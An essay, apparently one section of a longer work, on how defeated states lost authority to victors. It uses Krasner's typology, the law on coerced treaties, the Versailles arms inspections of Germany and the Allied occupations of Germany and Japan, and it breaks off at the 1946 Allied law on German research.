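# Sovereignty imposed on defeated states and sovereignty delegated by victors

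## Imposed, coerced, bargained and delegated authority

After major wars, states have lost authority to outside bodies in two ways. Victors have placed inspectors, occupiers and resource authorities over the countries they defeated. They have also given limited powers to institutions they designed themselves, such as the League of Nations after 1919 and the United Nations after 1945. The two are easy to confuse because both usually involve a signed treaty. The difference bears on the current question of whether countries would freely join an international monopoly on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) or whether stronger countries would impose it on them.

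Germany lost authority through defeat in 1919. On 7 May the Allies handed over the terms of the Treaty of Versailles, whose military clauses would bring Allied inspectors into the country. They allowed two weeks for written comments, according to HISTORY.com's *German cabinet resigns over Versailles deadlock* (2009). An ultimatum followed on 16 June, according to the chronology in Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, and on 20 June the cabinet resigned rather than sign. The Allied Supreme Council then ordered Marshal Foch to advance into Germany unless it accepted by seven in the evening on 23 June, according to *Diary June 20, 1919* on the hobbyist site WW2 Weapons. The new premier, Gustav Bauer, also opposed the treaty. He argued for signing anyway, to prevent the threatened resumption of hostilities, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *National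 Assembly Debate on the Peace Treaty* (1919).

Bauer's government tried to attach a reservation to the treaty. The Allies replied that Germany must accept the treaty as a whole or reject it, according to a press cable in the newspaper archive of the National Library of New Zealand. President Wilson's physician, Grayson, recorded in his diary that Bauer then asked for another 48 hours (*Cary T. Grayson Diary*). The final note announced that Germany would sign, "yielding to overwhelming power". The official who edited and sent the note reproduced the wording in *Arnold Brecht on the Versailles Treaty* (1966).

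In 1951, France signed a treaty with West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg that put the coal and steel industries of all six countries under a common authority. France faced no ultimatum, and no country would have used military force against it if it had stayed out.

### Sovereignty and delegation

Sovereignty is a state's claim to be the highest authority on its own territory, free of outside command. People use the word for other things too. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), separates four uses:

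- a government's ability to control what crosses its borders;
- the authority structures inside a state, and how well they work;
- the exclusion of outside authority, which he labels "Vattelian" after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel;
- recognition by other states as a body competent to make treaties.

The definition above matches the Vattelian use, which concerns authority (a recognised right to act) rather than control (the power to bring about an outcome). Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, treats that distinction as one of the most useful things in Krasner's work. For example, a government that cannot stop smugglers has lost some control, while one whose customs revenue goes to a foreign commission has lost authority, even if its ports run better than before.

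A state can keep one kind of sovereignty and lose another. The countries of eastern Europe had full diplomatic recognition during the Cold War while the Soviet Union dictated their domestic institutions; for a time a Soviet marshal was Poland's minister of defence. A state can also use its recognition to give away Vattelian sovereignty, as the members of the European Union did when they used their power to make treaties to set up a court and a monetary authority above themselves.

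Delegation is a grant of authority to an outside body that a state could realistically have refused to make. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define it more broadly, as two or more states empowering an international body to decide or act. Because their definition doesn't require that the states could have refused, a defeated government that signs away powers under threat of force could count as delegating them, and the contrast between 1919 and 1951 would disappear.

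### Krasner's four modes

Outside authority is common within states' borders, so its presence alone is weak evidence of how it was established. Krasner finds breaches of the sovereign-state model in every major peace settlement since 1648. He classifies them by whether one party's conduct depends on what another does and whether the arrangement leaves anyone worse off.

| Mode | Does conduct depend on the other party? | Is anyone worse off? | Example |
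|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | No | No | European Convention on Human Rights |
| Contract | Yes | No | Ottoman debt settlement, 1881 |
| Coercion | Yes | Yes | Minority clauses of the Treaty of Berlin, 1878 |
| Imposition | No | Yes | Polish minority treaty after the First World War |

In a convention, governments open their own conduct to outside scrutiny and expect some gain from doing so, but none makes its compliance conditional on the others'. If one signatory of a human rights accord mistreats its citizens, the rest have no reason to mistreat theirs. Some conventions place very little burden on the governments that join them. By 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments that existed, while the United States had ratified six.

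A contract is an agreement in which each state accepts limits in return for what the others do, and none is made worse off. Krasner's main examples are loans. No court can make a sovereign borrower pay, so lenders either charge high interest or ask for some control over the borrower's revenue. The Ottoman Empire, close to default in 1881, let its bondholders run a separate administration to collect certain taxes, and by 1912 that administration had more than eight thousand employees. This was a deep intrusion, but in Krasner's view both sides preferred it to the alternative.

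Coercion means securing agreement by a credible threat that leaves the target worse off, though the target can still refuse and accept the consequences. Economic sanctions are the plainest case, since the target can no longer keep its policy without being penalized. Strong states can get the same result without an explicit threat if they can set up an institution that benefits them whether or not others join, an ability Lloyd Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Imposition, at the far end of the same scale, means placing authority over a state too weak to refuse, so the outcome does not depend on that state's choice.

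A case's place on that scale depends on how much the target would lose by refusing. In 1878 the would-be rulers of Serbia, Bulgaria and Montenegro disliked the minority clauses that the European powers demanded, but they had some leverage, and recognition with clauses they might later evade was better than no recognition. Krasner calls this coercion. He adds that imposition also requires the major powers to act together, or at least to keep out of each other's spheres of influence. If they are at odds, even a weak target can find a protector.

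The criterion about being worse off has a weakness, since its result depends on the choice of baseline. On the evening of 23 June 1919 Germany was better off signing than facing Foch's army, and anyone who measured from that evening could call the treaty a bargain. Krasner answers that coercion and imposition remove the earlier situation, which the target preferred, from its options. He does not apply this very consistently. He classes the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as a contract, although the Holy Roman Empire had lost the war, because the emperor preferred religious toleration to more fighting. The same reasoning would make Versailles a contract, but he lists it as an imposition. The difference is probably bargaining strength. The emperor kept toleration out of the lands he ruled directly beyond the Empire, while Germany in 1919 could not get even a reservation to its signature.

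Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, thinks the typology is a major innovation but objects that Krasner offers no way to measure the size of a compromise. A clause on minority schooling and a foreign-run tax service both count as breaches, with no way to rank them.

A state's signature on a treaty does not settle which mode applies. After the First World War, both Poland and Czechoslovakia signed minority treaties with the victorious powers. Poland's required equal protection for all inhabitants and primary schooling in minority languages where numbers were considerable, and it barred elections on Saturdays out of respect for the Jewish Sabbath. Krasner classes it as imposition because Poland's leaders would have had no state to govern had they refused. He does not class Czechoslovakia's treaty this way, since its government wanted one to reassure its large German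 minority.

### Four tests

If the signature does not decide the matter, one has to look at what surrounded it and what came after. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Could the state refuse?
2. Do the same duties bind those who wrote the rules?
3. Who votes on decisions and amendments?
4. Can the state leave?

Whether authority is delegated or imposed depends on whether a state could have refused, and so on what would have happened if it had. Many cases fall in between. When governments founded the International Monetary Fund, the European members resisted giving it power to supervise borrowers' policies. The United States, which had the money, blocked nearly all of the Fund's lending for several years, and in 1950 the executive directors accepted conditions on loans in principle. The Europeans could have kept refusing, but the Fund would have remained almost inactive.

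Unequal duties are a warning sign that an arrangement was imposed or coerced. The victors of 1918 wrote minority protections for eastern Europe but never accepted matching ones themselves. No international agreement covered Britain's treatment of the Irish or American authorities' treatment of Asian and Black people. Inequality alone proves little, though, because a borrower and a lender always owe each other different things.

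Similar arrangements can distribute votes very differently. Serbia's creditors obtained a commission in 1895 to oversee the revenues pledged to them, and four of its six members were Serbian. After Greece lost a war with Turkey in 1897, a commission with one member for each major power took over much of the country's revenue. A Greek member of parliament argued that this commission suspended the country's independence. Krasner treats foreign lending of this sort as contractual, so that category can include very unequal arrangements.

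Amendments raise the same issue, because whoever controls them can change the bargain after everyone has signed. Parties to a multilateral treaty normally have a right to take part in amending it. Bothe (1967), in *Consequences of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, notes that the drafters of the modern law of treaties listed this right among those that might conflict with an aggressor's duties.

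The 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, by the United Nations' International Law Commission, do not allow a state to withdraw unilaterally from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, unless the parties evidently intended to permit it. The commentary gives peace treaties as an example of a kind of treaty whose character rules out withdrawal. In practice, however, the eastern European governments repudiated their minority treaties once it became clear that neither the great powers nor the League would enforce them.

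The answers may conflict. A state may freely join a body in which it has few votes and from which it cannot withdraw. This is still delegation, though perhaps unwise. The questions about duties, votes and exit also provide part of the measure that Philpott found missing, since their answers show how unequal an arrangement is in operation.

### What the law makes of consent under threat

For centuries a treaty signed under threat was as binding as any other. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) uses the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui to explain why. If a beaten enemy could later disown its promises, the winner would have reason to keep fighting until it had destroyed the loser instead of negotiating. Enforceable surrender terms therefore protected the weak as well as the strong. The argument was tolerable as long as war itself was legal.

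Legal acceptance of treaties imposed by force weakened when states began to outlaw war. In the Paris Pact of 1928, which 62 countries eventually ratified, states renounced force as a means of settling disputes. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League of Nations' Assembly declared that members must not recognise any treaty brought about in breach of the pact. The United Nations Charter of 1945 then prohibited the threat or use of force between states. Article 52 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, makes a treaty void if a party procured it by the threat or use of force in breach of the Charter's principles.

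The International Law Commission wanted a coerced treaty to be void, not merely voidable. It accepted that a state might conceivably wish to keep the treaty after regaining its freedom, but wanted the state to make that decision as a legal equal, in effect by making a new agreement.

"Force" here means armed force. Some members of the Commission wanted it to include threats to strangle a country's economy, and the Soviet bloc and much of the Global South also pressed for this at the conference that adopted the convention. The industrialised democracies mostly opposed it, and the conference settled for a non-binding declaration against pressure of any sort. A treaty that a government signs to escape sanctions can therefore be coerced in Krasner's sense and still be legally valid.

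The rule also applies only to unlawful force. The Charter permits self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council, so a peace treaty forced on a defeated aggressor can be valid. Under Article 75, the convention does not affect obligations that arise for an aggressor state from measures taken against its aggression in conformity with the Charter. Bothe, commenting on the drafts of both articles, thought Article 75 not strictly necessary. On his reading, a victim that defeats its attacker and compels it to sign a treaty has not violated the Charter, so Article 52 does not apply, provided that the victim does not seek unjustified advantages. The aggressor must still consent, so a treaty that the victors conclude among themselves does not bind it.

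The difficulty is who decides which side was the aggressor. Members of the Commission worried that a state might call a rival the aggressor to escape inconvenient treaties, so they tied Article 75 to measures that conform to the Charter. Bothe doubted that this would help much, since a government willing to call its rival an aggressor will also call its own actions self-defence. The problem matters now because of Russia's war on Ukraine. Rasmussen argues that several proposals for ending the war would produce void treaties, and Urbanová's *Validity of a Potential Peace Treaty Between Ukraine and the Russian Federation* (2024) applies Article 52 to the same war.

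The modern rule does not apply retroactively to 1919. The Commission held that a treaty's validity depends on the law of its own time, so peace treaties that victors had extracted before the modern ban on force remained valid. Bauer's government signed under threat of invasion, but its signature still bound Germany.

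## Arms inspection in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles gave officers of the victorious armies access to German barracks, arms factories and shipyards for seven years. They belonged to three control commissions, one each for the army, the navy and the air force. A control commission is a body of officials from the victorious states that supervises a defeated state's compliance on its own soil. The largest of the three, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, oversaw the destruction of millions of weapons before it left in January 1927. When Germany openly brought back conscription in 1935, the victors condemned the move but did nothing to stop it.

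Tanner (1992), in a history of the disarmament clauses for a United Nations research institute, traces the decision to disarm Germany, which had not been an Allied war aim, to the way the war ended. Germany had lost, but its army went home in good order and the arms industry of the Ruhr was intact. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, was campaigning to end conscription, and German disarmament would let him bring his troops home. President Wilson told the Allied leaders that the world had a moral right to disarm Germany. The French expected Germany to seek revenge whatever government it had, and valued disarmament as one of several ways to keep it weak.

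### The treaty's terms

Britain and France bargained over the size of the German army. Each feared that Germany's method of recruitment would become a precedent for its own army. Britain got the volunteer force it wanted for Germany, and in return France got a lower limit on its size. The limit fell during the talks from 400,000 men to 200,000, then 140,000 and finally 100,000.

Part V of the treaty, the military clauses, limited Germany to seven infantry and three cavalry divisions with at most 4,000 officers. The army could only keep order and guard the borders. The treaty dissolved the General Staff, the body of officers that had planned Germany's wars. Germany could have no tanks, armoured cars, poison gas, submarines or military aircraft. Tables fixed how many guns and rifles and how much ammunition the army could hold, and only factories the Allies approved could make them. Germany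 also had to demolish its fortifications west of a line 50 kilometres east of the Rhine.

Marshal Foch had also wanted to control military spending, but the Allies left that out. Germany later put money into weapons research and into "pocket battleships", which were fast and heavily armed. Their designers exploited a gap in the treaty, which capped displacement at 10,000 tons but did not limit the calibre of the guns.

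Germany had almost no part in the drafting. Its delegates could not attend the conference, though they could comment on the text. They offered to accept the main ideas of Part V if Germany entered the League of Nations at once as an equal and other states ended conscription within two years, but they would accept no supervision except the League's. The Allies refused to change the principles but moved some deadlines, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. For example, Germany got six months instead of three to demolish the Rhine fortifications.

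The Allies also caused themselves trouble later by telling the German delegation that Germany's disarmament was among the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments, and by writing the same purpose into the preamble to Part V.

A few months before the Allied governments required Germany to admit arms inspectors anywhere, they rejected a plan to inspect their own armaments. In February 1919 the French delegate Léon Bourgeois proposed that the League verify the armaments of all its members. Wilson replied that the United States Constitution forbade such control. Burns and Urquidi (1968), who describe the debate in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency, find this argument rather specious. When the French asked how anyone would know whether a state was keeping its promises, Wilson answered that members would have to trust one another's good faith.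 The commission drafting the League's Covenant voted the proposal down by 12 to 3.

### What the inspectors could do

Under Article 203, Germany would carry out the disarmament clauses itself while the commissions supervised. (In Iraq after 1991, by contrast, United Nations inspectors carried out the disarmament measures.) Article 205 entitled the commissions to go to any point in German territory as often as they thought desirable. The German government had to provide liaison officers, documents, labour and materials. Article 208 set out the military commission's duties, which Tanner breaks down into six stages:

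1. Germany declares where its weapons, fortifications and arms factories are.
2. Inspectors visit to check the declaration.
3. The commission takes delivery of the surplus weapons at places it selects.
4. Germany destroys them under supervision.
5. The commission identifies the factories that may go on making arms.
6. It supervises the destruction or conversion of the rest.

France wanted permanent controls, but the American delegation knew that the Senate would reject a permanent commitment of officers abroad. As a compromise, the Allies agreed that the commissions would leave once Germany had disarmed. Article 213 would still oblige Germany, for as long as the treaty remained in force, to help with any investigation that the League's Council considered necessary. The Council could order an investigation by majority vote, so Germany could not count on a friendly member to block one.

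The commissions had less power than their name suggests. Burns and Urquidi point out that the French word *contrôle* means inspection or auditing, which was mostly what the commissions did. If a factory manager refused to open a door, the commissions had to ask higher Allied bodies to apply pressure. Their mandate also covered only clauses with a deadline. The 23 deadlines applied to about half of the conditions in Part V. It was unclear who should supervise the permanent bans, such as the one on importing arms.

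Tanner counts about 400 Allied officers and 1,000 support staff, who made 33,381 control visits. His chart shows 39.5 months of actual inspection, or about 845 visits a month. His figure of 400 officers covers all three services and looks too low for the early years. General Charles Nollet, the military commission's president, put his own staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. The air commission started with 258 officers, and the naval commission still had 236 in August 1921. General Morgan, a British member of the military commission, nonetheless thought the staff far too small.

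Germany paid for the inspections, but estimates of the cost vary widely. The charges listed in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* add up to about 29 million gold marks. Tanner gives a figure of over 38 million by 1924 alone. TIME's *Momentous Transition*, a report from the week the inspectors' work ended, gives 15 million dollars, or roughly 63 million marks at the gold rate. The official figures cover only upkeep that the Allies charged through the reparations accounts, which may explain part of the gap.

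### The chain of command

The military commission in Berlin answered to a committee of Allied military advisers at Versailles, headed by Foch. That committee answered to the Conference of Ambassadors, which met weekly in Paris, while the Supreme Council of Allied heads of government kept the major decisions for itself. In practice, the Berlin commission gained considerable autonomy and competed with Foch's committee to advise the governments. German officials kept trying to bypass the commission and deal directly with the ambassadors, until the Allies prohibited this in 1922.

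The commission decided by majority vote, and Tanner gives two versions of how the votes were divided. France has three votes out of eight in his chart and four out of nine in a footnote. In both, Britain has two, and Belgium, Italy and Japan have one each. Belgium usually sided with France, so the two could outvote everyone else if France had four votes, but could only tie if it had three. The extra vote may be the American one, since after the Senate rejected the treaty, French officers took over the posts reserved for the United States. France held the chair and had the most votes on either count, and Germany had no vote.

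In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors changed the voting rule to unanimity, which gave the British officers a veto. Tanner reports that the commission's work slowed considerably as a result. It is hard to know how much the new rule contributed, because the occupation of the Ruhr stopped nearly all inspections in the same year.

### Delay and destruction, 1920 to 1922

The treaty required Germany to finish disarming by 31 March 1920, but it only came into force on 10 January that year, mainly because the Allies were waiting for the Americans. Apart from some trial inspections that the German government requested, nobody monitored the German army's demobilisation. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and the Allies could not check Germany's claim to have destroyed others, so the commission never had a reliable count to start from.

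The Allied control commission also had to decide what counted as war material. Morgan asked whether a field kitchen or a lorry counted. Factories could turn nitrogen compounds into fertiliser or gunpowder. General Bingham, the British officer in charge of the armaments branch, admitted that the machinery for making sporting rifles and military rifles was practically the same.

By the spring of 1920 Germany was well behind schedule in disarming, and the Allies disagreed about why. Lloyd George and the Italian premier, Francesco Nitti, thought the German government wanted to comply but could not because of the disorder in the country. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought the Germans were lying. Burns and Urquidi show why the disagreement mattered. Giving Germany more time made sense if it was unable to comply, but would only help it keep its weapons if it was unwilling.

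The inspectors were also divided, so they could not settle the argument. Bingham reported that, apart from some small incidents, he could not point to any definite violation of the arms clauses. The officers checking fortifications described passive obstruction that gave way slowly under pressure. When Foch's committee drafted a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith", Lloyd George had the words changed to "lack of goodwill".

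In July 1920 the Allies met German leaders at Spa, in Belgium, for the first time since the peace. General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army, asked for fifteen months to reduce it to 100,000 men. The Allies gave him until January 1921.

On 5 May 1921 the Allies went further, threatening in the London Ultimatum to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands at once. Germany was also falling behind on reparations at the time. It accepted, and by the autumn it had fulfilled most of the disarmament terms. Tanner gives the ultimatum much of the credit. The threat probably did contribute a good deal to the destruction of weapons, but less to the cut in manpower, since Foch's committee had already recorded an army of 100,000 men in December 1920. By the spring of 1922, according to press figures that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines,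 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

In September 1922 the Allies listed their remaining demands: a less military police force, the conversion of certain factories, the rest of the surplus weapons, figures on the stocks Germany had held at the armistice, and better laws on conscription and the arms trade. If Germany met these demands, the Allies would replace the commission with a smaller body. Germany replied that it had done enough and that any further supervision belonged to the League.

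### The Ruhr occupation and the general inspection

The threat of occupying the Ruhr had helped to get German weapons destroyed. French and Belgian troops carried out the occupation in January 1923, without Britain, because Germany had defaulted on its reparations deliveries. The German government adopted passive resistance and refused to cooperate with any arms inspection team that included French or Belgian officers. Three inspections went ahead without those officers that year, but Britain then declined to continue without its allies, and inspections virtually ceased until the autumn of 1924.

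The inspections resumed only after another ultimatum, in May 1924, and the arrival of a more conciliatory French government. Germany agreed to a general inspection of the whole country, expecting the commission to leave afterwards, though the Allies never promised that it would.

The general inspection ran from September 1924 to January 1925 (Hansard, 1925). Tanner reports over 2,000 visits and German compliance in 95 percent of cases. Burns and Urquidi, who count almost 800 visits in the first six weeks, conclude, however, that most of the breaches listed in 1922 remained and that the inspectors found many new ones. According to *Germany's Rifle Stores*, a July 1925 press report on Papers Past, the commission also considered Germany's armament as strong as in 1922, apart from a few instances.

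Both accounts can be right, because the percentage gives every case equal weight. The remaining five percent included a General Staff under another name, the training of short-term recruits and many factories that Germany had not converted. These mattered far more to Germany's ability to rebuild an army than thousands of correctly registered rifles did.

According to another press account, Papers Past's *Automatic Explosion Threat* (1925), the commission's report also describes how officials obstructed its inspectors. The army told inspectors to specify in advance the number and date of each document they wanted. When they managed to do so, it handed over the document but asked for it back before they could read it. At Potsdam, inspectors waited eight hours outside a locked building after seeing war material through the window. Someone hinted that an explosive device would go off if they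 broke down the door. At a factory in Wittenau, inspectors sealed the doors, but the material was taken out through the windows.

The inspectors relied heavily on informers. They offered rewards of up to 2.5 percent of the value of what an informer helped them find, capped at 10,000 marks, and paid them from money the German government had advanced. Tanner repeats a claim that the commission received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of some 60 million people. Informing was risky because German courts gave heavy treason sentences to people suspected of revealing secret depots.

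Violence was rare. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in October and November 1922. Tanner dates this to 1924, but his source, Burns and Urquidi, gives the 1922 dates. Bingham, who reported the incidents, stressed that they were unusual and that the work had gone smoothly overall.

### What Germany hid

Seeckt commanded the army until 1926 and evaded the treaty from the start. He spread the work of the banned General Staff over several sections of the army command and the defence ministry, so that no single office resembled it. He also trained his 100,000 men as a cadre around which a much larger army could form later.

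Other work took place abroad. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. Tanner also lists tank and artillery work at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and pilot training at Lipetsk. The German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague that kept up with submarine technology. Burns and Urquidi doubt that such arrangements with private firms broke the treaty.

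Accounts differ on how much the civilian government knew about the army's secret work, which matters because Lloyd George's policy relied on that government's good faith. Tanner writes that the army did not tell the politicians the extent of its dealings with the Soviet Union. Burns and Urquidi cite later research showing that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew about the secret work at least in general terms, and that some actively supported it.

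Burns and Urquidi compared the inspectors' findings with German documents captured after the Second World War and concluded that the inspectors had missed no important evasion. They add that people who violate treaties may not record it in writing. Their conclusion holds better for evasion inside Germany than outside it. They report that the Allies did not know about Germany's early collaboration with the Soviet Union, which became public only in 1926. Article 205 let the inspectors go anywhere in German territory, but it gave them no access to Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union.

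Neither Tanner nor Burns and Urquidi think that these evasions made Germany much stronger at the time. Tanner estimates that even if the army had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer men than France had on active service. It also lacked heavy weapons. He takes the secret research and testing more seriously because they kept German industry from falling behind. Burns and Urquidi attribute most of the increase in strength before 1933 to legal means, such as careful recruitment and good leadership.

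### Withdrawal

On 5 January 1925 the Allies announced that they would not leave the Cologne zone of the occupied Rhineland on schedule that month, because Germany had broken the disarmament terms (Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *January 1925*). In June they sent Berlin a list of thirteen violations. But by then Germany and its western neighbours were negotiating the Locarno Pact, in which they accepted their common borders, and neither side wanted a quarrel over police barracks. In October the arms maker Krupp began demolishing its great gun plants. The Allies evacuated Cologne by 31 January 1926, although they still had complaints. Allied troops stayed in the Rhineland outside this northern zone until 1930, although Tanner says the last of them left in January 1926.

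In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published details of the German army's work in the Soviet Union. The Allies took no action, and within days they agreed to end the commission and withdraw its inspectors on 31 January 1927. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, the two sides had settled over half of the more than a hundred points that were in dispute in June 1925, and they left fortifications and war materials for further negotiation. Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. TIME wrote that this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but argued that the Allies were right to leave because Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe. Morgan, who had wanted to hold Germany to the treaty, said the Allies had conceded the withdrawal to secure Locarno.

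One dispute ended in a successful inspection. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 works on its eastern fortifications, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. Germany refused to admit another inspection team but agreed to visits by individual technical experts, who confirmed by mid-1927 that the 28 had been demolished. Because the task was small, this is weak evidence that inspection works better when the inspected state has agreed to the terms.

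Article 213 was now the only control left, and the League never used it against Germany. In 1924 the Council had drawn up a scheme under which at least three experts of different nationalities would carry out any local investigation. It asked the defeated states to confirm that they would cooperate, but they did not. By the time the Council settled the rules, Germany had joined the League and had a seat on the Council. The only case to come before the Council under these rules concerned Hungary, after Austrian customs officers seized five carloads of machine-gun parts in 1928.

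Germany reintroduced conscription by a law of 16 March 1935, not in 1934 as Tanner states. The Council condemned the law and took no further action. In June 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's, which made the naval clauses obsolete. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland.

### Why the controls failed

One explanation is that coercion provoked resistance. Germans hated the inspectors, whose uniforms reminded them daily of their defeat, and blamed them for unemployment when arms factories closed. A slogan of the time, *wehrlos, ehrlos*, equated being defenceless with being without honour. General Wilhelm Groener argued in 1933 that the treaty had driven young men into paramilitary groups, including the Nazis, by abolishing conscription.

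The dates don't fit this explanation very well. Many of the paramilitary groups formed in 1919, before the treaty came into force and more than a year before Germany abolished conscription. Seeckt began planning to rearm in 1920, when the inspectors had barely arrived. He was implacably opposed to the treaty and would presumably have wanted a bigger army however the Allies had behaved. The main effect of resentment was probably to make concealment respectable. Local governments supported the illegal groups, and the courts punished people who helped the inspectors.

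The other common explanation, that the victors stopped agreeing with each other, fits the sequence of events much better. Germany destroyed most of its weapons while the Allies were making joint threats. The inspections collapsed in 1923, when France and Belgium acted without Britain. They ended for good when Britain wanted better relations with Germany more than it wanted full compliance, and France gave way. Krasner's account of imposition would predict this, since he thinks imposition depends on the major powers acting together. One of the main lessons of Richard Shuster's history of the inspections, *German Disarmament After World War I*, is likewise that united policies backed by sanctions are effective.

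Still, the victors had been less united than "stopped agreeing" suggests. They had disagreed about the purpose of disarmament since before the treaty, and about German good faith since early 1920. The change after 1922 was that they were no longer willing to threaten Germany together. Their disunity explains why Germany got away with evading the treaty, but not why it wanted to, so the two explanations compete less than they appear to.

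Tanner gives more weight to a third cause, which is that the members of the League never disarmed themselves. He thinks this contributed more to the settlement's failure than the Allies' decision to impose disarmament on Germany. Germany had a written assurance that its disarmament was a first step toward general disarmament. France would not reduce its forces without security guarantees, and this blocked negotiations for a decade. A conference on general disarmament opened only in 1932. That December the other powers accepted Germany's claim to equality in principle, and Hitler's government then insisted on it.

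This view has considerable merit, because a rule that binds only the loser is hard to defend indefinitely, especially for governments that have promised to follow it themselves. But it cannot explain Seeckt's early evasions, because in 1920 general disarmament had not yet had time to fail. Tanner is also not entirely consistent. He concludes that the resentment caused by coercive disarmament outweighed any gain in security, which puts much of the blame back on the imposition. It is also doubtful that general disarmament was possible. France would not disarm next to a neighbour it suspected of cheating, and every year that France kept its army gave German officers another justification for cheating.

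## Supreme authority in occupied Germany and Japan

The inspectors under the Treaty of Versailles depended on a German government that could stall them. In 1945 the Allies, whose armies occupied all of Germany, removed its government. On 23 May British troops arrested the ministers of Admiral Karl Dönitz, whom Hitler had named as his successor. On 5 June the American, Soviet, British and French commanders signed a declaration in Berlin by which their governments assumed "supreme authority with respect to Germany".

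The supreme authority that the four Allied governments assumed in Germany included every power of the German government, the High Command and all state, municipal and local bodies, according to CVCE's *Allied Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany (5 June 1945)* (1945). The four governments would fix Germany's borders later and stated that they were not annexing the country. Under Article 13, they could impose any further political, economic or military requirement, and Germans had to obey unconditionally.

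German officers had signed a military surrender in May, but no German signed the Berlin Declaration, which was an announcement rather than a treaty. Nobody could therefore argue that Germany had signed it under duress, as they could with the Treaty of Versailles in 1919.

### The Allied Control Council

Each of the four commanders governed his own zone on orders from his government, and together they formed the Allied Control Council to deal with matters affecting Germany as a whole. The Council was to come into being as soon as the commanders had signed the declaration, according to the agreed procedure in a US State Department telegram (1945), but it did not meet formally until 30 July.

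The Council's decisions had to be unanimous. France had not taken part in the Potsdam conference that summer, and in the autumn it vetoed the central German administrative departments that the other three powers had agreed on there. Each power tried to impose its own system in its own zone with little concern for the rest, according to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*. In March 1948 the Soviet commander walked out, and the Council stopped governing.

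Germany escaped inspection when the victors fell out in the 1920s. Their quarrels after 1945 did not free any Germans, because deadlock in the Allied Control Council left power with the zone commanders and their troops. Krasner's condition for imposition is that the major powers either act together or keep out of each other's spheres, and after 1945 they kept out of each other's spheres.

### Did a German state still exist?

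Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1945 that Germany had ceased to be a state. In his view, a state exists in law only while an independent government rules its people and territory. The Allies had declared that Germany had no central government, and they had taken over all its powers.

Kelsen also thought that the ordinary law of military occupation did not apply. An occupier holds enemy territory provisionally, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 require it to respect the existing laws unless absolutely prevented, whereas the Allies intended to abolish Nazi law and remake Germany's institutions. He concluded that the Allies held joint sovereignty over German territory, an arrangement lawyers call a condominium. It followed that nobody could sign a peace treaty for Germany and that any later German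 government would represent a new state.

The Allies had disclaimed annexation, which made their claim to supreme authority harder to justify. The British lawyer Robert Jennings replied in 1946 that victors who could have annexed Germany could also assume lesser powers, and that they had taken over its government without ending the state's existence. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result that year when Kuechenmeister, an interned German, sued for his release. It accepted the Foreign Secretary's certificate that Germany still existed as a state and that Britain was still at war with it. In 1973 West Germany's constitutional court held that the German Reich had survived 1945 but lacked the institutions it needed to act. Tanner, however, writes in passing that the state ceased to exist.

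Later practice mostly favoured Kelsen's critics. German nationality continued, and West Germany took responsibility for the Reich's pre-war debts. But the dispute was about whether the German state had survived as a legal person. The two sides were close on the question of authority, since under either theory no German body could claim sovereignty in June 1945.

### Indirect rule in Japan

Japan still had a government when it surrendered, and the United States decided to govern through it. American planners had prepared for direct military government but changed the plan after the fighting stopped (Tanaka, 2013, *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy*). The surrender document of 2 September 1945 placed the emperor and the cabinet under the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, the American general Douglas MacArthur. His headquarters sent directives to a liaison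 office in Tokyo, which passed them to the ministries. Japanese officials, police and courts carried out the directives, and the American Eighth Army checked the results.

The arrangement concerned only administration, although it looks like shared rule. Before surrendering, Japan had accepted the terms of the Allies' Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, and a Japanese minister might have argued that those terms bound both sides. The US government ruled this out. In a memorandum to President Truman that September, approved by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department official Dean Acheson explained that the United States would honour the Potsdam terms because they were its own stated policy, not because it had a contract with Japan (Acheson 1945). When MacArthur ordered the release of political prisoners and the dismissal of the home minister in October, the cabinet resigned and the next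 one complied.

MacArthur also had a nominal superior in the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries that met in Washington. According to Tanaka, the Commission decided occupation policy, which the American government passed on to MacArthur. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China each had a veto. On matters the Commission had not yet decided, the American government could issue interim directives on its own. It could then veto any attempt to reverse them, so the other ten members had little control over ordinary policy.

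Constitutional change was an exception, because it required the Commission's agreement. But the Commission first met on 26 February 1946, thirteen days after MacArthur's staff had handed the Japanese government a new constitution they had drafted.

### Licensing German science

The occupiers' control of research went much further than anything in the Treaty of Versailles. The Allied Control Council's *Law No. 25* (1946), which the four commanders signed on 29 April 1946, sorted research by its purpose and by the equipment it needed:

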